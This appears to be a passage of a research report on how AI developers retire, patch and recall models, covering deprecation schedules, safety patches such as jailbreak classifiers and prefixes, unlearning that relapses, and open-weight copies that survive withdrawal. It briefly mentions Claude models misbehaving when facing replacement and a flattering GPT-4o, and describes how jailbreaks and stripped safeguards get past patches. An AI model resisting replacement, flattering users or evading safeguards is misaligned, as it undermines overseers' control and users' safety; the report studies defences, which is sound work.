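OpenAI hasn't always kept to its schedule. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, giving only three months' notice and no safety reason. A user complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice." In March 2023, the company shut down its Codex programming models three days after announcing the closure, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

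Anthropic once promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model. For retirements announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days, by its own listed dates. It also sets each new model's earliest retirement date at a year after release. Shorter notice is inconvenient for customers, but it means old versions with weaker safeguards disappear sooner.

Pinning makes some patches harder to deliver. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed, normally for 18 months, and that security patches to the serving software won't affect the model's outputs. But a patch that makes a model refuse dangerous requests has to change its outputs, so Microsoft would need to put a filter around the model, release a corrected version under another name, or use its emergency power. Customers on its standard service can choose to upgrade when a new default version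 appears, only when the old version is retired, or never. Those who choose never to upgrade keep the old version until its retirement date, when it stops working.

Microsoft normally offers a new model first on servers that may process a request anywhere in the world, then within broad zones such as the EU, and last in single regions. If a localization law confines a customer to one region, that customer may be the last to get a corrected model. Microsoft's automatic upgrades can bring a replacement model to a region that lacked it, but they roll out one region at a time.

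### What retirement leaves behind

A retired model usually still exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again and let researchers study them. Anthropic also cites tests in which Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the more speculative possibility that retirement matters to the models themselves.

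Preserving the weights helps with safety work because engineers can check old models to find out when a fault first appeared. It also means the weights can still be stolen. One of the corrections O'Brien and colleagues describe is destroying a dangerous model, which would conflict with Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights unless the company made an exception.

Retiring a model does not always end access to it, either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anyone checking whether a retired model is still available therefore has to send it a request.

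### One model, five end dates

Partner clouds scheduled Claude 3 Haiku to run for months after Anthropic retired it, as Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and AWS show.

| Service | End date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | 20 April | 0 |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | 23 August | 125 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most regions | 10 September | 143 |
| Amazon Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo | 13 November | 207 |
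| Amazon Bedrock in Canada | 27 November | 221 |

Cloud platforms can retire a model later or earlier than its developer does. Anthropic ended Claude 3 Sonnet on its own platforms in July 2025, while AWS scheduled it to run in a few regions until November 2026. Google Cloud planned to drop Claude 3 Opus in August 2025, five months before Anthropic did.

The delay may be partly financial, since the developer can charge remaining customers a higher price during an older model's last months on Bedrock. These dates are planned, so they are little evidence of how fast a cloud company could act in an emergency. In June 2026, partner clouds suspended Fable 5 within hours. But the dates show that a developer can't assume a model is gone everywhere once its own servers stop running it.

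Versions of a model that customers have trained further can remain in use even longer. In June 2026, Microsoft's schedule had GPT-4o ending on 1 October 2026 but let customers run such versions until October 2027. On OpenAI's own service, they end with the original model in January 2027. If a customer's version inherited a fault from GPT-4o, it could remain in use on Microsoft's cloud for more than eight months after OpenAI had switched off its own copies.

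A contract can remove the mismatch between a developer's retirement dates and a cloud platform's. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety, instead of having separate dates for Bedrock. This is close to the 2023 recommendation in *Deployment corrections* that developers bind partners to their corrections. AWS lists no other model with this arrangement.

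### On-premise and air-gapped sites

On a customer's own machines, the vendor's control depends on the contract and the network connection. Google updates its connected hardware remotely, and the customer can choose the maintenance hours. At an air-gapped site, the customer, a partner company or Google itself may carry in and install each release, so even Google's staff may need the customer's permission to bring in a fix.

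Microsoft runs the servers in its cloud for US government agencies and can retire models there, with notices 60 and 30 days ahead. This differs from an air-gapped system, though people sometimes confuse the two. Microsoft usually offers one version of a model at a time, and the old and new versions overlap for only 30 days, so agencies have less time to test a replacement than most commercial customers do.

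Microsoft sells packaged copies of some smaller AI models, such as those for speech recognition and translation, for customers to run on their own machines. The ordinary package must report its usage to Microsoft and stops answering if it can't do so for long. The package for offline machines uses a licence file with an expiry date. Microsoft can't stop an offline copy before that date, but the copy won't run afterwards unless the customer gets a new file.

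An expiring licence works as a slow recall. If licences last a year, customers bought them at evenly spread times, and Microsoft refused every renewal after finding a fault, copies would run for another six months on average. That is too slow for a dangerous model, but expiry still limits how long a forgotten copy can run, provided nobody tampers with the software or the machine's clock.

The French developer Mistral, which supplies models that customers run on their own servers, has limited power to withdraw them under the research licence it introduced in 2024. If a holder breaks the terms, Mistral can end the licence and the holder must then delete every copy, but Mistral has to rely on the holder to do so. A fault in the model is not a breach by the holder, so the clause gives Mistral no obvious right to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Commercial customers negotiate their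 own contracts, which may give Mistral more power or less.

Hospitals and defence ministries often choose on-premise deployment so that no vendor can interrupt their work. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 now requires US agencies to insist on this.

### Why customers resist updates

A new version can be better on average and still break something that used to work. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a company has 100 test cases. The old model passes 90 of them, and the new one passes 94 because it fixes 7 failures and introduces 3 others:

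94 = 90 + 7 − 3

The developer can truthfully announce an improvement, but if the three negative flips are in the company's billing software, the company was better off with the old model.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) study what customers can do when a provider changes a hosted model without telling them. As an example, they cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The drop makes the model seem much worse at programming than it was, because the later version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but which stopped the code from running. Failures like this are common in software that passes a model's output straight to another program.

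Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what the model must do, test each type of risk separately, and block an update that fails. A company might require 95% of database code to pass its tests, every data file to have the right format, and no security violations. An average score would hide a failure in one category.

The researchers tested the idea with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Password and database functions mostly stayed stable, but tasks requiring structured data varied more. Sonnet 4 answered one request in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information the prompt hadn't asked for. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change.

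The trial shows that such tests can find differences between models, but it is weak evidence about silent updates. Most comparisons were between models with different names, which a customer would expect to behave differently. The database failure could easily be due to chance, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and used a chat website that doesn't reveal the exact model version.

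The proposal works best for customers who pin a model version, because they can test a replacement before switching. When a provider changes a model under the same name, customers can only notice the damage afterwards and fall back on another model if they have one ready.

### The case for forcing updates

If every customer can block an update until it passes the customer's own tests, a safety patch will arrive late or not at all, and the people who refuse it may be the ones who most need it. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. That doesn't explain every objection, since some users wanted GPT-4o for ordinary creative work, but a user who depends on a flattering model is badly placed to judge whether to give it up.

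The case for requiring a patch is stronger when the old version can be misused. A company that keeps that version so its billing software stays stable gets the benefit, while strangers bear the risk that someone will use it to plan an attack. Neither the company nor the attacker has much reason to accept the patch.

Forced updates can also do harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that someone who relies on a chatbot for personal advice may suffer when it changes without warning. A negative flip could also disable a safety check that a hospital had built around the old model's output format.

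Developers can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the pinned model and changing the system around it. In 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model better trained to handle them, even when the user had selected another. Adding a safeguard classifier is also a narrow change, since it affects only the requests it blocks. It seems reasonable to impose these changes on everyone immediately but give customers a few weeks to test new weights, unless the fault is too serious for a filter to contain.

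### Emergency removal against objections

A serious fault of that kind would test the safety exceptions in the retirement policies. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to shorten their notice periods, but their policies set no minimum notice for an emergency and no procedure for customers who disagree. Their published retirement records include no case where either company used the exception over the objections of customers or a cloud partner. Anthropic's deprecation history doesn't list the June 2026 suspension, presumably because the company never meant to retire the models.

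The closest these cases came to a dispute was in August 2025, when users protested the removal of GPT-4o and OpenAI gave in within about a day. It could do this because it had removed the model to simplify its product, not because it considered the model too dangerous to keep. The April rollback was even easier because few people were attached to a version that was days old. A developer that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would face similar anger from users, and would also have to deal with companies whose products had stopped working and partners with contracts. It might also be unable to explain the danger without telling attackers how to exploit it on the copies still running.

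## Experiments on patching a model without replacing it

A developer can avoid much of the anger over a withdrawal by patching the model instead, because customers keep the version they know. In laboratory tests, the best patches stop most of the attacks or toxic text they target, but most of these tests used small models and fixed lists of prompts. The researchers also installed every patch themselves, so the tests did not measure how many deployed copies a patch would reach.

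### What a patch can change

The table compares the main kinds of patch. Most of its figures come from *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM. The adapter's size comes from *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones. The classifier's time comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

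| Patch | How it works | Time to make | File to send | What the running copy must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Puts text before every conversation | Minutes | A few kilobytes | Include the text with each request |
| Safeguard classifier | Checks requests and answers with a separate, smaller model | 16–24 hours | About 3.4 GB for 1.7 billion weights | Route its traffic through the classifier |
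| Learned prefix | Puts trained numbers, instead of words, before every input | 1.7 GPU-hours | 4.7 MB | Attach the prefix to each input |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the model's layers | About 2 GPU-hours | 35 MB for a model with 1.7 billion weights | Load the adapter |
| Retrained weights | Changes the model's own numbers | About 96 GPU-hours | 13 GB for a model with 7 billion weights | Load a new model file |

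A developer can do everything in the last column itself on a model it hosts. If the model runs on someone else's machine, whoever controls that machine has to cooperate, however small the file is.

File size also matters less than it might appear from the table. Arif and colleagues estimate that a customer with a 100-megabit connection could download the full 13 GB model in about 19 minutes, far less than the weeks a cautious company may spend testing it. Small patches are more useful for phones, slow connections and models many times larger.

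Giving a model new instructions is the quickest way to patch it and usually the weakest. Arif and colleagues tested a one-line safety instruction as a baseline on three models they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The instruction cut the share of unsafe answers from 68% to 28% on one model but only from 70% to 57% on another, and automated jailbreaks still succeeded every time. A developer would write better instructions, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, where a new system prompt was only a stopgap before the rollback.

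### Classifiers that learn from new jailbreaks

Researchers have repeatedly published defences against jailbreaks that others then broke, sometimes within hours. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed the less ambitious goal of watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears.

The researchers tested the idea on six known kinds of jailbreak, showing each defence a few examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind for the defences to learn from. The best of five methods retrained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless questions. After seeing one example of each kind, it cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%, on average across GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless questions than before. Simple text-matching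 rules also did well against the original attacks but much worse against modified ones.

These percentages are relative to the success rate before the patch. If half of all attempts had worked before it, about 3% of the modified ones would still work afterwards, which may be enough for a persistent attacker. Peng and colleagues also prepared the modifications in advance, so nobody studied the new classifier to find a way around it. Their method starts from a jailbreak that the developer has already noticed, and noticing it is often the slow part.

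The Chinese security company Sangfor has used a similar method on a commercial product since April 2026. Its security team confirms a new threat and collects at least 30 examples from customers, its own testers or published research. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain a classifier with 1.7 billion weights. According to Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, staff spend about 2 hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples, and the computers need about 5 hours to write the training examples, 3 to check them and 6 to retrain the classifier. Some updates need 8 more hours of training. Staff working by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours.

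Between April and June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over. One update raised the share of requests for help with gambling that the classifier caught from 43% to 99%, and cut the share of harmless gambling questions it wrongly blocked from 18% to 1.5%. An update also cut the share of harmless role-play requests it blocked from two-thirds to below 2%. So a faster patch needn't mean more false alarms, at least if the developer trains on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. It did mean more false alarms with the classifier Anthropic made for Fable 5.

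Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence that a developer can make a useful safety patch within a day. But their measured time starts only when staff begin to confirm a threat that someone has already noticed, and it ends before the release review. Their classifier reads one request or exchange at a time, so an attacker who works towards a dangerous answer over a long conversation may get past it. They tested it on real traffic and published attacks, but not against people trying to defeat the latest version.

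The size of the protected model matters less for a classifier than for other patches, because a classifier is a separate model. It still matters somewhat, because a very capable model may understand a disguised request that a small classifier can't interpret. None of these experiments tested a classifier of this size with one of today's strongest models.

A classifier also has to work everywhere the developer installs it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testing showed bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the complete system in each deployment environment. Under that recommendation, a developer that sends one classifier to three partner clouds has to test the complete system on each cloud.

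*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a safeguard that needs no retraining. It runs scheduled searches, such as weekly or monthly, for newly published attacks and adds them to a reference library that it consults when checking requests. This would suit an on-premise customer, who could import a new library without changing any model. With monthly updates, though, a published jailbreak might work for weeks.

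### A prefix that imitates a safer model

Arif and colleagues designed a patch that makes a model less likely to write bad answers, rather than blocking them as a classifier does. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra lists that don't correspond to any words, and the serving software puts them in front of every input. For the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size.

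Training changes only the prefix, which the researchers call *P*. Ideally they would choose the *P* that minimises

average over prompts *x* of KL( safer model's answer to *x* ‖ old model's answer to *P* followed by *x* )

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. That requires access to the safer model's probabilities, which a company may not have, so the researchers approximate it in two stages. They first train the prefix to reproduce the safer model's answers. Then they show it pairs of answers, one from each model, and train it to prefer the safer one. Stopping after the first stage left the text fluent but almost as toxic as before, while using only the second made the text much less fluent.

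They tried this on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. The table gives one model for each.

| Test | Unpatched | With a safety instruction | With the prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries (LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights) | 99% | 83% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Sentences with gendered words (Vicuna, 13 billion) | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
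| Unsafe answers to harmful requests (Mistral, 7 billion) | 70% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but each has a weakness. Elsewhere in the paper, the patched LLaMA-2's toxicity rate is 18% in one test and 43% in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On gender bias, the patch changed Vicuna's wording much more than its tendencies. The patched model stopped using words like "he" and "she," but a measure of its underlying preference for one gender's pronouns fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the safer model.

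The perfect score on harmful requests is less impressive because the researchers had created the fault themselves by training the model to comply. The patched models' fluency scores also match those of the safer models to four decimal places, probably because both gave the same stock refusals. The researchers tested general knowledge only for the toxicity patch, so it's unclear how often a model with the refusal patch refuses ordinary questions.

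On two of the three models in the toxicity test, the patch lowered scores on a standard knowledge exam by less than a point. On the third, Aya-23, the score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The prefix slows the model by about 2.5%, compared with 24% for an adapter that reduced toxicity slightly more.

The refusal patch also stopped three kinds of automated jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models. But one of the attacks was simplified, and another was limited to five queries per harmful request. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether the patch would stop stronger attacks. They tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

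A more practical problem for a developer is that later patches can weaken earlier ones. After the toxicity patch, 43% of prompts still led to toxic text. When the researchers trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, that rose to 58%, even though they mixed in old examples to prevent forgetting. Training it to refuse harmful requests as well raised the figure to 85%. Averaging three separate patches worked even worse, leaving toxicity almost where it had started and making the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests than with no patch. The paper's conclusion that users can simply join several patches together seems too optimistic, because this method struggled with three and software companies expect to issue dozens of fixes for one product.

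A fairer test would use faults that a model really has and check how a patch affects its responses to similar prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) does this for patches that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. It starts with harmful prompts that the model has answered, then tests whether the patch also stops the model from answering reworded versions and whether the model still answers harmless prompts that look similar.

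### One patch for a family of derivatives

People often train a downloaded model further for coding or another specialised job, which can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Repairing each of these derivatives separately would take far too long. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested whether one small patch could repair all of a model's derivatives.

The researchers gave the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts, recorded its internal state after each one, and averaged the states for each type of prompt. The difference between the two averages is a "direction" in the model's internal space associated with recognising and refusing harmful requests. The patch strengthens that signal by 20% in each layer. The calculation needs no training and takes a minute or two on a single older GPU. The patch is an adapter that an operator can attach to any derivative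 of the same base model and later remove.

The main panel had 14 models with 1 to 2 billion weights, made up of two original chat models, from the Llama and Qwen families, and 12 derivatives. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. They also tried the patch on a few larger models, at a stronger setting of 40%. The table shows how the derivatives' average scores changed.

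| Change in score | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 1.7 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Refusing cyberattack help | +2.9 | +9.0 | +3.9 | +3.1 |
| Accepting harmless requests | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −7.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Average of the four | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

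On the small Llama models, further training had lowered the score for refusing harmful requests from 55.8 to 50.9, and the patch raised it to 59.3. The patch didn't restore the general ability that the derivatives had lost. The larger models became safer but refused many more harmless requests, and the 27-billion-parameter models ended up slightly worse on average. This suggests that patching may work less well on models many times larger, although each of the larger groups tested had only four derivatives.

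The patch also harmed some derivatives, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight in the small Llama group scored lower overall after the patch, including a coding model and a cybersecurity agent. When the researchers recalculated the patch with a different set of harmless prompts, one of those three improved instead. A developer could probably design a better patch, but couldn't safely send it to every derivative without testing it on each one.

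The scores are uncertain. Three AI judges rated the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Relying on just one judge could turn a safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi describe the sizes of the changes as rough indications and make no claim about attackers who adapt to the patch. They also warn that someone could misuse a published patch to weaken refusals, so they favour releasing patches in stages, after a review. These precautions limit the method's use in an emergency, when the developer would want to publish the patch as widely and quickly as possible.

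### Whether unlearned knowledge stays away

Unlearning is a kind of retraining meant to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, but the knowledge often comes back.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues tested whether harmless training can bring back facts a model has unlearned. They used invented facts so they knew exactly what the model had learned and from where. Their Llama-2 model, with 7 billion weights, had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer gave their names. Then they trained it a little more on harmless questions about other authors, and it gave the forgotten names again.

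The form of the questions mattered more than the subject. Questions worded like the forgotten ones brought the names back even though they concerned different people. Questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, had less effect, and with one unlearning method they had none. In another test, meaningless filler text restored about as much unlearned Harry Potter material as text about Harry Potter did. A company could therefore accidentally undo an unlearning patch with training data that no safety reviewer would question.

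Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the material in many ways before the model unlearns it is a partial remedy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another, which is to change weaker patterns in the model's internal signals. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strongest patterns, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changing weaker patterns reduced the recovery in tests on hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. But in *BLADE* (2026), both a new unlearning method and its strongest rival became less effective when the researchers retrained the models, which had only 1 and 3 billion weights, on the forgotten material.

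*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that common unlearning methods suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that even successful removal may not be enough, because a capable model can use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. It considers filtering the training data before release more durable, but filtering can't fix a model already in use.

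Unlearning is therefore most promising for hosted models, where outsiders can't train the weights. A developer that lets customers train their own versions would still have to check each one to see whether the removed knowledge had returned.

### Matching a patch to the right version

An adapter contains corrections to the numbers in one particular model, so it may not work on a different one. *LoRA-X* (2025) points out that this becomes a problem whenever a developer updates the base model or a user switches to a compressed version.

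Sometimes the mismatch is obvious because the old adapter can't attach to the new model. The new phone model in *Heirloom*, for example, has fewer layers than the old one, a different internal design in most of them, and a larger vocabulary. An updated model with the same layout is more dangerous, because the old adapter loads normally but may not work properly. In the *ReLoRA* (2026) experiments, every updated model performed worse with the old adapter than the original model had. If the adapter is a safety patch, an administrator could record the machine as fixed when the patch is doing very little.

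Prefixes also have to be trained separately for each model they patch, although Arif and colleagues could use a safe model from one family to produce training examples for another.

An adapter's label is a poor guide to which model it fits. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and examined 80 of the results at random. Only 6 passed its checks. Two-thirds of those that loaded were for a different base model. Many of these would work well on the right model, so the audit shows that a search by name often finds the wrong file, not that most adapters are broken.

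Ordinary software has tools that refuse to install incompatible parts. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, found that no such tool enforces the link between an adapter and its base model. They also found that operators can't reliably restore an earlier working combination of an AI system's parts, so a customer who installs a bad patch may have trouble undoing it.

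Suppose a developer has released three versions of an open-weight model, and other people have made 1,000 derivatives of each. Making one adapter per version would require three patches instead of 3,000. *TRACE* (2026) proposes this approach for companies that host their customers' fine-tuned models. It should be easiest there because the company knows which base each customer used. On a public download site, the developer would have to rely on labels to identify each derivative's base version. A derivative that combines two base versions might not match any of the three patches.

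A classifier is often the better choice for a mixed fleet. It reads text, so it doesn't depend on the exact weights of the model it protects. The operator needs enough spare computing power to run it and has to keep it switched on.

### Holders who decline the patch

Anyone who holds a model's weights can omit or undo any of these patches. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still recommends releasing add-on safeguards with open-weight models, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give honest companies safeguards they can build on.

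None of the patching studies measured how many holders would accept a patch. The invented example in the opening section, where a correction reached 78% of use after a month, shows how much this matters. If the patch there were a classifier that stopped 93.6% of jailbreaks, it would prevent

0.78 × 0.936 ≈ 0.73

or 73% of the successful ones, assuming attackers stayed with the copies they already used. Perfecting the classifier would raise this only to 78%.

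It is therefore important to know, before releasing an open-weight model, how dangerous it would be without its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers of most leading open-weight models have published no such tests, and lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known exception. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high-risk capabilities. If that is right, an unpatched copy of gpt-oss is much less worrying than an unpatched copy of a stronger model.

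## What happens to copies after open weights are withdrawn

Deleting an open-weight model from a website removes only that copy. In the withdrawals that journalists and users have documented best, other people re-uploaded the same files within hours or days, and some of those copies are still online. No authority ordered the host websites to remove the copies, so these cases don't show whether a government could do better than the developers did.

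### How copies spread

Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. When a developer deletes a model's original page there, the effect on users depends on what they have.

| What the user has | What it is | After the original page disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A program that names the model | Code that fetches the weights from the developer's page | Fails, unless the machine kept the file from an earlier run |
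| Mirror | An identical copy that someone else uploaded | Keeps working |
| Compressed version | A copy that stores each weight less precisely, to fit a smaller machine | Keeps working |
| Derivative | A model that someone trained further or merged | Keeps working, though an adapter still needs the original weights |
| Container image | A program packed together with the software it needs | Works if the weights are inside, fails if it has to fetch them |
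| Private copy | A file on someone's own disk | Keeps working, and outsiders can't see it |

Many users get a model from someone other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Companies' models fell from 69% of downloads up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often by compressing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

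These repackagers make a withdrawal harder because their copies remain available after the developer's page disappears. They could also make a patch easier to deliver, since a developer could reach many future downloaders by asking three groups to replace their files with the corrected version. The groups could refuse, and people who had already downloaded the old file would still have it.

### What download counts leave out

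A download count measures requests for a file, and some come from software that never uses the model. For example, a popular program for running models automatically fetches a small, outdated one whenever the program's developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting each user once a day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. In their rankings, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This shows trends better but leaves out continued use of older models, which a recall may well concern.

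Download counts can also be too low. One download may serve a whole company, and people can share a file without visiting Hugging Face again. The study's national figures show where developers are based, not where downloaders live, so a regulator can't use them to determine how many copies are in its country.

The biggest gap in the data for studying withdrawals is that they cover only models that were still public at the time of collection. A deleted model's own history is missing, so nobody can use the data to compare its downloads before and after deletion. Re-uploaded copies do appear, under their new owners' names.

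### Whether warnings and updates reach the copies

A developer or security company might warn users about a model without taking it down. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The database flags a model as vulnerable if its file may run malicious code when loaded, its design hides a trigger that changes its answers, or it contains operations that are unsafe while it runs. It would not flag a model merely for explaining how to make a weapon.

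Of the flagged models, 3,765 were declared to be made from another model. Only 136 had served as the base for others, and four of those accounted for about half of the 419 derivatives. Anyone trying to warn the derivatives' owners would therefore have a manageable list. But the researchers found derivatives through labels that uploaders write themselves, so the true number is probably higher. A popular chat model would also have many more derivatives. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

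A flaw can persist in copies of a model after the original is flagged. One flagged model, a small text classifier with 655,000 downloads, uses a file format that lets hidden code run when a program loads the model. People made 24 derivatives of it, and only four use a safer format. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the derivatives, so it's unclear how many inherited the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 3,757 of the flagged models named in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. Some of those projects had published software packages, 185 in all, mostly container images. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public web apps also used flagged models. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, the researchers found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or whether it was safe.

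These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because the most frequently named model is a dummy that Hugging Face made for software tests, and some of the code may be older than the warning. They also don't measure the effect of a withdrawal. If Hugging Face deleted a model's page, a program that only names the model would stop working on a new machine, whereas a warning on the page doesn't affect a program that never reads it.

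Even a developer's official copies of a model can differ. Developers often keep training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 325 model families with 904 versions. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common of eight patterns, which covered 39% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped and often continued on one after stopping on the other. The developer of one Indonesian language model updated GitHub repeatedly in the summer of 2020 but left Hugging Face untouched for three months, then copied over only some of the changes.

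The researchers measured when activity happened on each site, not whether a particular fix moved from one to the other, and many of the changes concerned documentation. The 15.8-day figure therefore doesn't show how long a safety patch would take, and a developer with an urgent fix would surely hurry. But the delay arises before any user downloads anything, and a stranger who maintains a mirror has less reason than the developer to keep it current.

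### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft's WizardLM research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models whose largest version it rated slightly below GPT-4. The team deleted the models a few hours later. Microsoft requires an internal safety board to approve every model before release, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. The team told users on Hugging Face that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity test. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again.

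By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported. Microsoft would have had little legal basis for objecting, because the team had published the two available versions under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them. OctoAI, a cloud company, had also begun to sell access. According to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, it had only just launched the model when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model running and ran its own toxicity test.

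More than two years later, in July 2026, the mirror that alpindale, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had put on Hugging Face was still receiving 9,808 downloads a month. MaziyarPanahi, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, offers compressed versions. These matter because the largest published version has 141 billion weights, and the size of such a file is roughly

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

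The model takes up 282 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is far too much for a home computer, but about 70 GB at 4 bits, so an enthusiast with an expensive machine could run it.

Most people would still rely on a company to run a model as large as WizardLM-2 8x22B. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many hosting companies, and its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* states that no provider has offered the model since 18 November 2026. Commercial hosting therefore lasted 31 months after Microsoft withdrew the model. It probably ended because customers had moved to better models.

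The withdrawal may have worked for one version, a model with 70 billion weights. The team had promised to publish it within days but hadn't done so when it took the others down, so nobody had been able to download a copy to re-upload.

WizardLM-2 is weak evidence of how people would treat a model known to be dangerous. Microsoft withdrew it because of a skipped test rather than a known fault, so the people who copied it had no particular reason to think it would hurt anyone. If Microsoft had announced that the model gave real help with a weapon, Hugging Face might have removed the mirrors and OctoAI might have switched it off.

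### Stable Diffusion 1.5: still popular after removal

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images that developers had used to train such models, contained links to sexual images of children. It also identified version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. LAION took its index down at once and published a cleaned one eight months later, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online.

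Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Whatever Runway's actual motive, that explanation gave other websites no reason to remove their copies.

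Copies were soon easy to find. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, a community page, was created within about a week of the removal and showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, a count that normally covers the previous 30 days. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* provides a file identical to Runway's original, and flishh's mirror, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still up in August 2026. DeepInfra, a cloud company, still listed the model on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page a year after Runway removed it.

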